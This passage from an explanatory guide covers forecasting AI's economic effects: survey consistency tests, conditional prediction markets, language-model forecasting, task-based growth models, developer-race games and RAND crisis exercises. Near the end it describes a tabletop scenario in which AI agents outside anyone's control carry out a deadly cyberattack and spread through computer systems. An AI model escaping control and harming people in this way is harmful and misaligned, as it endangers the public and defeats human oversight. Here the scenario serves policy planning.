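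The rule is exact for averages, but surveys usually collect medians, which can differ from averages if a respondent sees a small chance of very high growth. Whether the forecasts are averages or medians, the unconditional one must lie between the lowest and highest conditional ones. If no scenario gives more than an even chance of growth above 4 per cent, the three together can't either, so the unconditional median can't be 4.5 per cent.

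Karger and colleagues used both tests. As printed in their appendix, the first flags a respondent only if the gap is more than five times her unconditional forecast. For a participation forecast of 61 per cent, the gap would have to exceed 305 percentage points, which is impossible. The range test therefore did most of the screening. Experts could revise flagged answers, and Karger and colleagues then dropped any that still failed. Their growth chart includes 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public, who were not given a chance to revise.

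They also flagged respondents who disagreed with more than 85 per cent of the sample about the direction of AI's effect. Such respondents may be consistent, and asking them to review their answers could push them towards the majority. The whole procedure changed the results only slightly. For example, the economists' growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5 to 3.3 per cent.

These tests have to be applied to one person at a time. Here are three invented respondents, each of whom is perfectly consistent:

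| | P(rapid) | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.1 | 8% | 2% | 2.6% |
| Ben | 0.5 | 3% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Carla | 0.4 | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Group median | 0.4 | 8% | 2% | 2.6% |

The group medians imply an unconditional forecast of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 per cent, but the median unconditional forecast is 2.6 per cent. The medians are inconsistent because they come from different people. Averages can also be inconsistent, since the people who give rapid progress the highest probability may also expect it to have the smallest effect.

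A group's combined forecasts can be consistent even when its members' individual forecasts are not. The economists' average probabilities and median conditional growth forecasts for 2030 imply growth of 2.47 per cent, very close to their unconditional median of 2.5 per cent, but inconsistent respondents could have produced the same match. An author should therefore test each respondent's forecasts for consistency and report how many failed and by how much.

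### Observing a law and passing one

In the last part of the survey, respondents estimated the effects of six policies. One was retraining support, which would pay up to $25,000 a year for up to two years of courses for people leaving jobs at high risk of automation. The median economist thought it would raise labour force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point, or by a full point under rapid progress, and would raise growth by 0.1 points, or by 0.2 under rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the survey's organisers, equates the full-point rise in participation to 2.76 million people.

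Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise labour force participation by more than retraining would, and a universal basic income to lower it by 2 percentage points. Yet about 72 per cent of them supported retraining, and only 14 per cent supported the job guarantee. Among the public, 57 per cent supported the job guarantee.

The estimated effects are small compared with the noise in the answers. Economists first gave a median growth forecast of 3.3 per cent under rapid progress. When asked to assume that none of the six policies was in place, they gave a median of 3.0 per cent, even though they already thought each policy unlikely to pass. Subtracting each person's own baseline removes some of this noise, but a median effect of 0.2 points is still best read as small and positive.

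Karger and colleagues told respondents to ignore the circumstances in which a policy might come about. An invented case shows why this matters. A serious AI accident has a probability of 0.2. A law on AI passes with probability 0.8 after an accident and 0.1 otherwise. Deployment slows with probability 0.6 after an accident and 0.1 otherwise. The law itself has no effect on deployment.

| | Probability | Law passes | Law passes and deployment slows |
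|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.096 |
| No accident | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.104 |

The probability that deployment slows, given that the law passes, is therefore 0.104 / 0.24, or 43 per cent. Without the law, it is 0.096 / 0.76, or 13 per cent. The law appears to make a slowdown 30 percentage points more likely, even though it has no effect on deployment. This is because learning that the law has passed raises the probability that there has been an accident from 20 to 67 per cent, and accidents slow deployment.

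If a government passed the law regardless of whether an accident had happened, deployment would slow with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20 per cent, the same as if the government did nothing. *Causality* (2018), a paper in decision theory, argues more generally that observing a variable's value and setting it call for different updates, because only observing the value tells us something about its causes.

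A respondent who answers 43 and 13 per cent has made no mistake, and her answers would pass the consistency test, since 0.24 × 43 + 0.76 × 13 is about 20. But an official would be wrong to treat her answers as the effect of the law.

### Conditional prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. To compare policies, an organiser can open a separate market for each option. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) describes how the organiser cancels all trades on the rejected options after the decision.

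In the invented case, well-informed traders would pay 43 cents for a contract on a slowdown if the law passes and 13 cents for one if it does not. Traders who priced both at the true causal figure of 20 cents would lose money, so the incentive to be accurate, the usual argument for markets, pushes prices towards the answer that misleads the official.

One remedy is to split the contracts by the common cause. Traders would then price a slowdown at 60 cents if there is an accident and 10 cents if there isn't, whether or not the law passes, so the law's apparent effect disappears. But somebody has to think of the accident beforehand, and each further cause multiplies the number of markets and leaves fewer traders in each. The organiser must also avoid splitting by anything the law itself changes, since that could hide a real effect.

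Officials could instead read the prices just before they decide, when everyone knows whether there has been an accident. This works if the traders know everything relevant that the officials know. If a ministry has a confidential report of a near miss, traders will still learn something from its decision.

With a lottery, no one has to list causes. If a coin toss decides whether the law passes, traders can infer nothing about accidents from its passage, so both contracts trade at 20 cents. An organiser could toss the coin in only one case in ten, but would have to cancel the trades in the other nine, because the prices would still be 39 and 13 cents if contracts also paid out when legislators decided. Cancelling most trades gives traders less reason to do research, and few legislatures would leave a national law to chance even one time in ten.

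Researchers can ask survey respondents about an intervention, as Karger and colleagues did, by having them suppose that a law passes for reasons unrelated to the state of AI. People can answer this, although some will probably still imagine the circumstances in which such a law would usually pass. A prediction market can't settle a contract on the same question unless something like a lottery decides whether the law passes.

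A separate problem is that markets used to guide decisions can reward traders for false reports. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a set of conditional markets plus a rule for choosing an option based on their forecasts. The problem can arise under the obvious rule, which is to choose the option with the best forecast. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), an overview of related market designs, cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that even a neutral, fully informed trader may profit by getting a worse option chosen.

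Suppose a trader knows that policy A would succeed with probability 0.80 and policy B with probability 0.60, while the market puts them at 0.75 and 0.30. Under a common scoring rule, her expected reward for correcting a forecast is the square of its error, or 0.0025 for A and 0.09 for B. If she reports honestly, the organiser chooses A and cancels the trades on B, so she earns 0.0025. If she instead lowers A to 0.50 and raises B to 0.60, the organiser chooses B and she earns 0.09, which is 36 times as much. She loses nothing on her false forecast for A because the organiser cancels those trades.

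The remedy is again to choose partly at random. If every option has some chance of being chosen, and the reward rises as that chance falls, a trader can expect the same payoff as in separate ordinary markets. Rewards for an option with a 5 per cent chance would need to be 20 times as large. *Securities Based Decision Markets* notes that the organiser can still give the most promising options high probabilities. But the organiser must sometimes carry out a policy that traders expect to do worse, and the payoff guarantee applies only to traders who don't look beyond their current trade.

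### Warning signs and the experts' record

Conditional probabilities can help identify warning signs even when they don't measure a law's effect, because a warning sign doesn't have to cause what it warns of. The institute behind the Karger survey has developed a method called conditional trees that uses them this way. Interviewers ask an expert which earlier events would most change her forecast of a distant outcome. They then ask how likely each event is, and what she would forecast if it does or doesn't happen. Later events add further branches.

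Suppose an expert gives a 10 per cent chance that clerical employment will halve by 2040, and a 20 per cent chance that a large bank will replace most of its clerks with AI agents by 2030. Her employment forecast would rise to 30 per cent if the bank did so and fall to 5 per cent if it did not. She also gives even odds that agents will pass a new test of office skills, but her forecast would rise only to 11 per cent if they passed and fall only to 9 per cent if they failed. It is therefore worth watching the bank rather than the test. The method finds only events that an expert thinks of, and she may not change her mind as much as she predicted.

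Experts have a poor record of forecasting AI progress itself. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. Experts are coming to expect faster progress. Karger and colleagues report that another expert panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability than their own respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts.

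This record bears on the probabilities that respondents assign to each scenario. If a respondent shared the economists' median growth forecast for each scenario, but raised the probability of rapid progress from 14 to 50 per cent and lowered that of slow progress to 10 per cent, she would forecast unconditional growth of 2.9 per cent in 2030 instead of 2.5 per cent. Her conditional forecasts may be wrong too, but underestimating how quickly AI systems learn mathematics is weak evidence that she has misjudged how quickly firms will reorganise around them.

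### Language models as forecasters

Language models can answer conditional questions far more cheaply than economists paid $100 an hour. The simulated panel on German energy policy had no real outcomes to check its answers against. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested six models on studies whose results came out after the models' reported knowledge cut-offs. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials. Because a trial assigns an intervention at random, forecasting its result means forecasting the difference the intervention causes, known as the treatment effect.

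Vivalt gave the models, without web access, the plans that researchers had registered before their trials. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The mean squared error, which penalises large misses, was 0.021 for the model, 0.035 for that average and 0.040 for a forecast of no effect.

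The models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonably well calibrated. For five of the six models, the 80 per cent intervals contained the true result 75 to 83 per cent of the time, and wider intervals tended to go with larger errors. Conditional forecasts need this calibration because much of the variance in the economists' forecasts came from individual uncertainty.

Some of the results might have been in the models' training data. Vivalt excluded papers with signs of earlier disclosure and had the models report any result they recalled. She also removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best, and the models still beat the average of the remaining papers. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

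The sample is a more serious limitation, because only 1,459 of 14,103 draft questions passed every step of matching and screening, and those came from 36 papers with unusually detailed plans. Models tended to do better with longer plans, which suggests that an author should describe a scenario's conditions fully before asking a model or a person what would follow. Vivalt had no human forecasts of the same effects to compare with the models' forecasts.

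Most trials also test modest changes in a familiar economy, where a forecaster can draw on similar interventions. Neither experts nor language models can draw on earlier trials of an economy in which agents can do a fifth of all paid work. A growth model can show a reader exactly how its answer would change if firms adopted agents for 60 per cent of suitable tasks instead of 30, but experts and language models cannot.

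## Working out the first effects of a deployment shock

Before putting a shock through a growth model, an author has to describe it in numbers. In the invented economy, agents can do tasks that make up 20 per cent of the wage bill, and firms adopt them for 30 per cent of those tasks, so agents take over 6 per cent of all paid work, which is the size of the shock. The author must also decide how fast the shock arrives, which sectors it affects and how long it lasts.

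If firms hand over the work across ten years, they displace about 0.6 per cent of paid work a year, and could do most of this by not replacing people who leave. Layoffs are far more likely if they do it in one year. If the full 6 per cent of paid work is spread evenly, it comes to two or three hours a week for each full-time worker. If it all falls on office clerks, who together earn 15 per cent of the country's wages, they lose 40 per cent of their work.

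The saving may not last. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, suggest that AI companies are currently keeping prices low to grow quickly. If the cost of using agents for a task that costs 100 in wages later rose from 70 to 90, the saving would fall from 30 to 10 per cent, and some firms would give the work back to people.

Greater capability also takes time to displace work, because firms must first deploy it. Doubling adoption would raise displaced work from 6 to 12 per cent. Doubling the share of tasks that agents can do would have the same effect only if average adoption stayed at 30 per cent. If that share doubled overnight, no firm would yet be using agents for the new tasks, so average adoption would drop to 15 per cent and displaced work would stay at 6 per cent until adoption rose.

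### From affected tasks to GDP

When agents cut the cost of a task from 100 to 70, the economy has labour and equipment worth 30 left over, which can produce something else worth 30. Adding up these savings over all the affected tasks gives

productivity gain ≈ s × m × d × c

where s is labour's share of GDP, m is the share of the wage bill that goes on tasks agents can do, d is the share of those tasks for which firms adopt agents, and c is the proportional cost saving. Multiplying s by m gives the GDP share of the tasks within the agents' reach. The result is a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting from 1978, and many economists have followed Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, in applying it to AI.

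For the invented economy,

0.60 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0108,

or about 1.1 per cent of GDP. Employers find other uses for half of the displaced work within the period, so 3 of the 6 percentage points remain unplaced. (Anyone who moves on to checking the agents' work counts as reabsorbed.)

The size of the cost saving affects the gain but not the displacement. If agents saved firms only 5 per cent, they would still take over 6 per cent of paid work, but the gain would shrink to 0.2 per cent of GDP. Economists call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but yields little gain.

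The 1.1 per cent is a one-off rise in the level of GDP. Spread over ten years, it would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Published estimates come in both forms, so they are easy to confuse. Lane (2026), in *AI and the euro area economy*, a European Central Bank speech, cites Acemoglu's finding that AI is unlikely to raise productivity by more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years, and a median estimate by Aghion and Bunel of 0.68 percentage points a year. Over a decade, Aghion and Bunel's estimate adds up to about ten times Acemoglu's.

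### When the approximation fails

The formula's 1.1 per cent productivity gain assumes that everyone whose labour was freed has found other work and that the economy has as much capital as before. In the invented economy, half of the freed labour is still idle at the end of the period. It would have produced about 1.8 per cent of GDP (3 per cent of the wage bill, times labour's 60 per cent share), which is more than the productivity gain. If the chips, electricity and engineers behind the agents all came from other uses, GDP would be about 0.7 per cent lower than before, even though each unit of labour and capital still in use produced more. If they were all additional to what the economy already had, GDP could be up to 1.8 per cent higher.

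The formula is also less accurate for large shocks. Suppose agents did every task within their reach at no cost. Those tasks make up 12 per cent of GDP, so the formula gives a gain of 12 per cent. If the economy needed all its tasks in fixed proportions, the other 88 per cent of costs would remain and output could rise by 14 per cent at most (1 / 0.88). If firms and customers could partly switch towards the free tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output could rise by 29 per cent. Output would be limited in both cases because people would still have to do the remaining tasks, which economists call bottlenecks or weak links.

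Lane describes a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend heavily on reorganising around a new technology and measured productivity falls before it rises. An author who applies the formula to the first year of a deployment shock may therefore predict a rise in measured productivity when it actually falls. The formula also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it misses new products and faster research.

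### From capabilities to unemployment

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the task-based formula inside a model of the American economy up to the start of 2030. Its three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme, have no probabilities attached. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published the working paper in September 2026. The researchers used Anthropic's model, Claude, as a research and writing assistant, and they state that the views are their own and not necessarily the company's.

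The model assumes that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14 per cent of the economy's tasks, weighted by wages, and that people use it for 10 per cent of those. In the substantial scenario, these shares rise along S-shaped curves to 30 and 40 per cent by 2030, so AI performs 12 per cent of all tasks. Korinek and colleagues measure the gain on each task in logarithms, and their value of 0.45 corresponds to a cost saving of 36 per cent. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, and the exact solution is 0.029.

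The next step divides AI's work into automation, where AI does a task alone, and augmentation, where it helps a person. This split affects who receives the income but not the productivity gain, which depends only on the cost saving. In the substantial scenario, AI automates three-quarters of the tasks it performs, or 9 per cent of all paid work. One new task for people appears for every four that AI automates, so the net loss is just under 7 per cent.

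Automated work needs data centres and other capital. If investors supplied any amount of capital at the old rate of return, workers would receive the whole gain and the average wage would rise by 5.5 per cent. Korinek and colleagues instead assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the price of renting it. The rental price then rises by 4.6 per cent and the average wage by only 1.9 per cent, before accounting for job search. The extra capital is why GDP rises by 8.3 per cent when productivity rises by only about 3 per cent.

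Finally, the model moves people between jobs. It divides workers into a cognitive group (managers, professionals, sales and office staff), who make up 62 per cent of employment, and everyone else, whose tasks AI does not affect. Demand for cognitive workers falls, but their wages take about a year to fall halfway to the level at which firms would employ them all. In the meantime, firms stop replacing people who leave and then lay off others. Those who lose their jobs can look for work in either group, but a month of searching outside their own group is only 8 per cent as effective as a month within it, compared with 17 per cent in normal times.

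The table gives the main inputs and results for the start of 2030. The cost savings are percentages converted from the paper's logarithms.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on each | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's tasks that it automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
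| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
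| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

By the formula, productivity rises 20 times as much in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. AI can affect 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it for three times the share of those tasks, and the gain on each (in logarithms) is 2.7 times as large. Adoption therefore contributes slightly more to the difference than either of the other two factors. The median forecast of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, 3.3 per cent growth for 2030 under rapid AI progress, falls between the modest and substantial scenarios.

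In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because labour receives a much smaller share of a much larger GDP. Owners of capital receive almost all of the gain. Among workers, the cognitive group's total pay falls by 31 per cent, and everyone else's rises by nearly the same amount.

The model produces higher rates of reabsorption than the 50 per cent in the invented economy. In the extreme scenario, AI automates 27 per cent of paid work and unemployment rises by about 8 percentage points, so the economy has reabsorbed very roughly 70 per cent of the displaced work by 2030. In the substantial scenario, the figure is about 90 per cent. The model derives these rates from its assumptions about wages, new tasks and job search, but it leaves out the fall in demand that layoffs can cause.

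### How much depends on two economic assumptions

Korinek and colleagues reran the scenarios with different assumptions about capital and wages. If the capital stock grows by only 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its rental price, the average wage in the substantial scenario ends up 1.6 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, instead of 2.1 per cent higher. In the extreme scenario, it ends up 9.2 per cent lower instead of 9.7 per cent higher. The prediction that AI raises average wages therefore depends on investors supplying capital readily. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred value for capital's response to its rental price is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by arguing that a world market finances computing capacity, which takes only a year or two to build.

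They also say that economists have no agreed value for how slowly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages adjusted immediately, they would fall by 42 per cent and cognitive unemployment would be 2.6 per cent. If they took about seven years to adjust halfway, cognitive wages would be 2.8 per cent higher than without AI, but unemployment would be 24 per cent. A headline such as "18 per cent of office workers unemployed" therefore depends as much on the assumed speed of wage adjustment as on assumptions about AI.

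Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in how people expect AI to affect jobs. Readers can partly guard against this because the paper sets out its equations and inputs, and an online tool lets anyone change them. Some starting values come from Anthropic's data, including the 14 per cent figure for the tasks AI can affect, which is based on records of how people use Claude at work. Korinek and colleagues call this figure conservative, partly because it gives half weight to tasks where Claude only assists.

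The model can also convert people's beliefs about AI into economic outcomes. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, how often it will work alone and how long displaced workers will take to find jobs. About 3,300 answered every part. Running each person's answers through the model gave a median GDP gain of 8.6 per cent by 2030 and unemployment of 4.6 per cent, close to the substantial scenario. Unlike the survey of economists, this method doesn't ask anyone to forecast GDP, so respondents' results can differ only because of their answers about AI and job search. However, all the results depend on the model's economic assumptions.

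### Why other models give different answers

Acemoglu's low estimate uses inputs similar to those of the modest scenario. According to the forum essay *contra acemoglu on ai*, he assumes that about 20 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI and that 23 per cent of those are affected, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. His estimate of 0.66 per cent then implies an average saving of about 14 per cent of the affected tasks' total cost. The modest scenario has 20 per cent of tasks within reach, 20 per cent adoption and a productivity gain of 0.7 per cent. The main difference is speed, since the modest scenario reaches its gain by 2030 and Acemoglu allows ten years.

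According to the essay, Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important channels. This objection is a good reason not to treat 0.66 per cent as a forecast of everything AI will do. But in his summary, Acemoglu makes the calculation conditional on AI's effects coming from cost savings and productivity improvements on individual tasks, so a critic who expects AI to transform research is disputing that condition.

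Estimates also vary because researchers count affected work differently. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. The share of jobs exposed by this definition is not a share of tasks, and entering it in the formula as one gives a meaningless result.

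*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the wide range of estimates largely to disagreement about AGI, which AI researchers tend to expect and economists mostly do not. The low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models. This explains the most extreme forecasts, but not the twentyfold difference in productivity gains between the modest and extreme scenarios, because in both scenarios AI is still unable to perform half or more of all tasks in 2030.

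Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, drop that limit. (Anton Korinek is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.) They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over ever more complex tasks as computing power grows. While many tasks still need people, labour is scarce and wages are higher than the return on an equivalent amount of capital. The scarcity ends when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

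K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units that do equal amounts of work on an automated task. With their starting values of 4.6 and 1, the threshold is 82 per cent. Beyond it, there is too little human-only work to occupy everyone, so some people must do tasks that machines can also do, and the wage falls to what a machine would earn. Building more machines raises the threshold, which is why Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment.

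*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises four scenarios and identifies the distribution of task complexity as the main difference between them. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages grow indefinitely, output at about 2 per cent a year. In two AGI scenarios, machines can do everything after 20 years or after five. Growth then settles at 18 per cent a year, but wages collapse before automation is complete, after about three years in the faster case. In the fourth scenario, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has made labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether there are always some tasks too complex for machines.

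The 18 per cent follows from the chosen parameters. Once machines can do everything, each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year. Subtracting 0.10 for wear and 0.04 for households' preference for spending now, and then dividing by 2 to reflect their wish for steady consumption, gives 0.18. Growth in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario is close to this, at 15.4 per cent, but it comes from AI spreading to more tasks and saving more on each, so it would slow as AI took over the last of the cognitive work and the savings levelled off. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, growth continues because machines can build more machines without help from people.

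Korinek and Suh also model a natural bottleneck, where 10 per cent of income goes to something nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals. Wages then peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after about 25, even in the business-as-usual scenario. The economy eventually stagnates. Growiec and colleagues expect a weaker constraint, because the slowest-growing essential input would be computers and robots, which people or machines can keep building.

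*GATE* (2025), a model from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, makes the pace of automation depend on investment instead of setting a date. Spending on chips, data centres and research raises "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The compute used to train AI systems determines which tasks they can do, and the compute used to run them determines how much work they do. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. Users of the model can slow this process by making capital harder to expand or human and machine work harder to substitute for each other.

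Two of GATE's simplifications matter for deployment. First, an imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximise households' consumption over time and, in the basic version, knows exactly what the investment will achieve. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment and slow automation. Second, displaced workers either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force for good. The invented economy reabsorbs 50 per cent of displaced workers, halfway between these extremes.

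The models differ most in how they represent research. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, because research receives a nearly fixed share of GDP, good ideas become harder to find, and the benefits take decades to accumulate. New ideas also don't improve AI in that model. In GATE they do, since research on chips and algorithms increases effective compute, which leads to more automation. When Korinek and Suh let machines automate research as well as production, output can in theory become infinite in finite time, which at least shows that the equations are missing some limit. An author who uses the Anthropic Institute's model but expects AI to speed up AI research has to build this into the assumed paths for the reach of AI and the saving per task, because the model doesn't generate it.

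## Modelling how firms, laboratories and governments respond

First-round effects don't include anyone's reactions to the shock. For example, a rival developer may release its own agents sooner, or a government may restrict how agents are used. To include these reactions, an author needs a response rule for each actor, and there are five common ways to get one.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | Typical failure |
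|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Triggers and the action that follows each | The same response every time | Low, once somebody has written the rules | A situation arises that no rule covers |
| Optimising actors | Aims, options, limits and beliefs | Each actor's best choice, which changes with conditions | Moderate | Real organisations choose differently or want something else |
| Games between rivals | Players, order of moves, and payoffs for every combination of choices | Combinations in which no player gains by switching alone | Low for small games | The payoffs are guesses, or several outcomes are stable |
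| People playing roles | A briefing, a cast and a facilitator | Decisions, with the players' reasons | High for each run | Few runs, and organisers who influence the result |
| Language models playing roles | The same briefing, as a prompt | Thousands of decisions, with written reasons | Low for each run | Choices that depend on the wording and the model |

An author can mix these, for example by giving insurers fixed rules and asking former officials to play the government.

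### Fixed rules and optimising actors

A fixed rule links an action to a trigger. For example, a regulator might order human review if complaints about insurance claims double within a year. *IFPV* (2026), a paper on military planning software, describes rule-based war simulations as easy to interpret and repeat, but finds that they handle open-ended tactics and intelligent opponents poorly. The insurance rule has a similar gap. If complaints rose by 90 per cent in each of two years, the simulated regulator would do nothing, even though complaints would have reached 3.6 times their initial level.

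An optimising actor chooses whatever best serves its aims. In an invented example, an AI agent saves an insurer $20 on its easiest claim and loses it $20 on its hardest, with the other claims spread evenly between. The insurer gives the agent the easier half, because the agent saves money on those. If a new law adds $10 to the expected cost of every claim an agent settles, the insurer gives it only the easiest quarter. A model that assumed insurers always send half their claims to agents would show no change. An optimising insurer that looks ahead might cut back before the law takes effect.

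People often depart from the best choice in predictable ways. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a pot of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people frequently reject offers below about 30 per cent of the pot (Teo, 2026, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*).

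The author may also be wrong about what a company or ministry wants. A laboratory that wants to maximise profit might delay a risky release, while one that wants to stay ahead of its rivals might not.

### A game between two developers

An optimising insurer can treat the law as given, but a developer deciding when to release an agent has to consider what its rival will do. In an invented example, two developers, Alder and Birch, can each deploy an agent now or test it for another six months. The payoffs are in billions of dollars, with Alder's listed first.

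| | Birch waits | Birch deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Alder waits | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Alder deploys | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Birch waits, Alder earns 8 by deploying and 6 by waiting. If Birch deploys, Alder earns 3 by deploying and 1 by waiting. Alder therefore earns more by deploying, whatever Birch does, and Birch is in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both deploy and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had waited.

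It doesn't help if Alder chooses first and in public. If Alder waits, Birch deploys and leaves Alder with 1, so Alder deploys.

If many customers would rather wait for a tested agent, Birch might earn 5 instead of 8 by deploying alone. With the other payoffs unchanged, Birch would now respond to Alder publicly waiting by waiting too, since 6 is more than 5. If Alder deploys, Birch still deploys. Alder can therefore expect 6 from waiting and 3 from deploying, so it waits, and Birch then waits too.

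The outcome depends on the order of moves as well as the payoffs. If the companies chose at the same time, Alder would still do better by deploying, whatever Birch did. Birch would expect this, so both would deploy. If Alder's payoff from deploying alone also fell to 5, there would be two stable outcomes: both companies wait, or both deploy. Suppose Alder thinks Birch will wait with probability p. Waiting is then worth 6p + 1(1 − p) to Alder, and deploying is worth 5p + 3(1 − p), so waiting is better only if p is more than two-thirds.

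Birch also has to believe that Alder won't go back on its decision. Under Alder's original payoffs, once Birch has committed to six months of testing, Alder could earn 8 instead of 6 by deploying after all. If Birch expects that, it will deploy straight away.

A study that RAND describes in its *Policy Currents* newsletter finds that the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma over AGI. Each might rush because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. Or both might decide that the risks of rushing outweigh the benefits of being first. This second case corresponds to lowering the 8 in the table to below 6, but the mathematics doesn't determine which number is right.

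### RAND's simulated crises

RAND has asked people to play out similar decisions in its "Day After AGI" exercises, which it runs on a platform called Infinite Potential. In the Two Moonshots scenario, players learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks the government for help.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs, in which players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive action. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. In terms of the game, the players, who were former officials and analysts, disagreed about the payoff from deploying alone and could not settle the question in two hours.

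Each session has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss options that their fictional staff have drawn up. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts look for common themes.

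*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

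The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed for the attack. They considered an attack by China an act of war, which might require moving forces to forestall Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. A few measures made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

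This suggests a response rule in which the government reacts to what it believes about an attack, so the scenario has to specify what officials know and when they learn it. The possibility of further attacks also pushed players towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. But they doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale, so a rule that assumes such a shutdown within hours would need a separate argument.

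Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. In one session, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts. The players' discussions are better evidence of what informed people would consider than of what a particular cabinet would do.

The method also influences the findings. The notetakers listened for capabilities and plans that the government might need, and the reports recommend new ones. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends better disease surveillance and more intelligence gathering for a biological scenario called Viral Uplift. The needs may be real, but an exercise designed to find them is unlikely to show that the government's existing capabilities and plans are sufficient.

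### What a few repeated exercises can show

In Intelligence Rising, an older tabletop game, players represent developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu as well as governments such as those of the United States and China, and try to direct the development of AI over several rounds. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years reported that races were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain.

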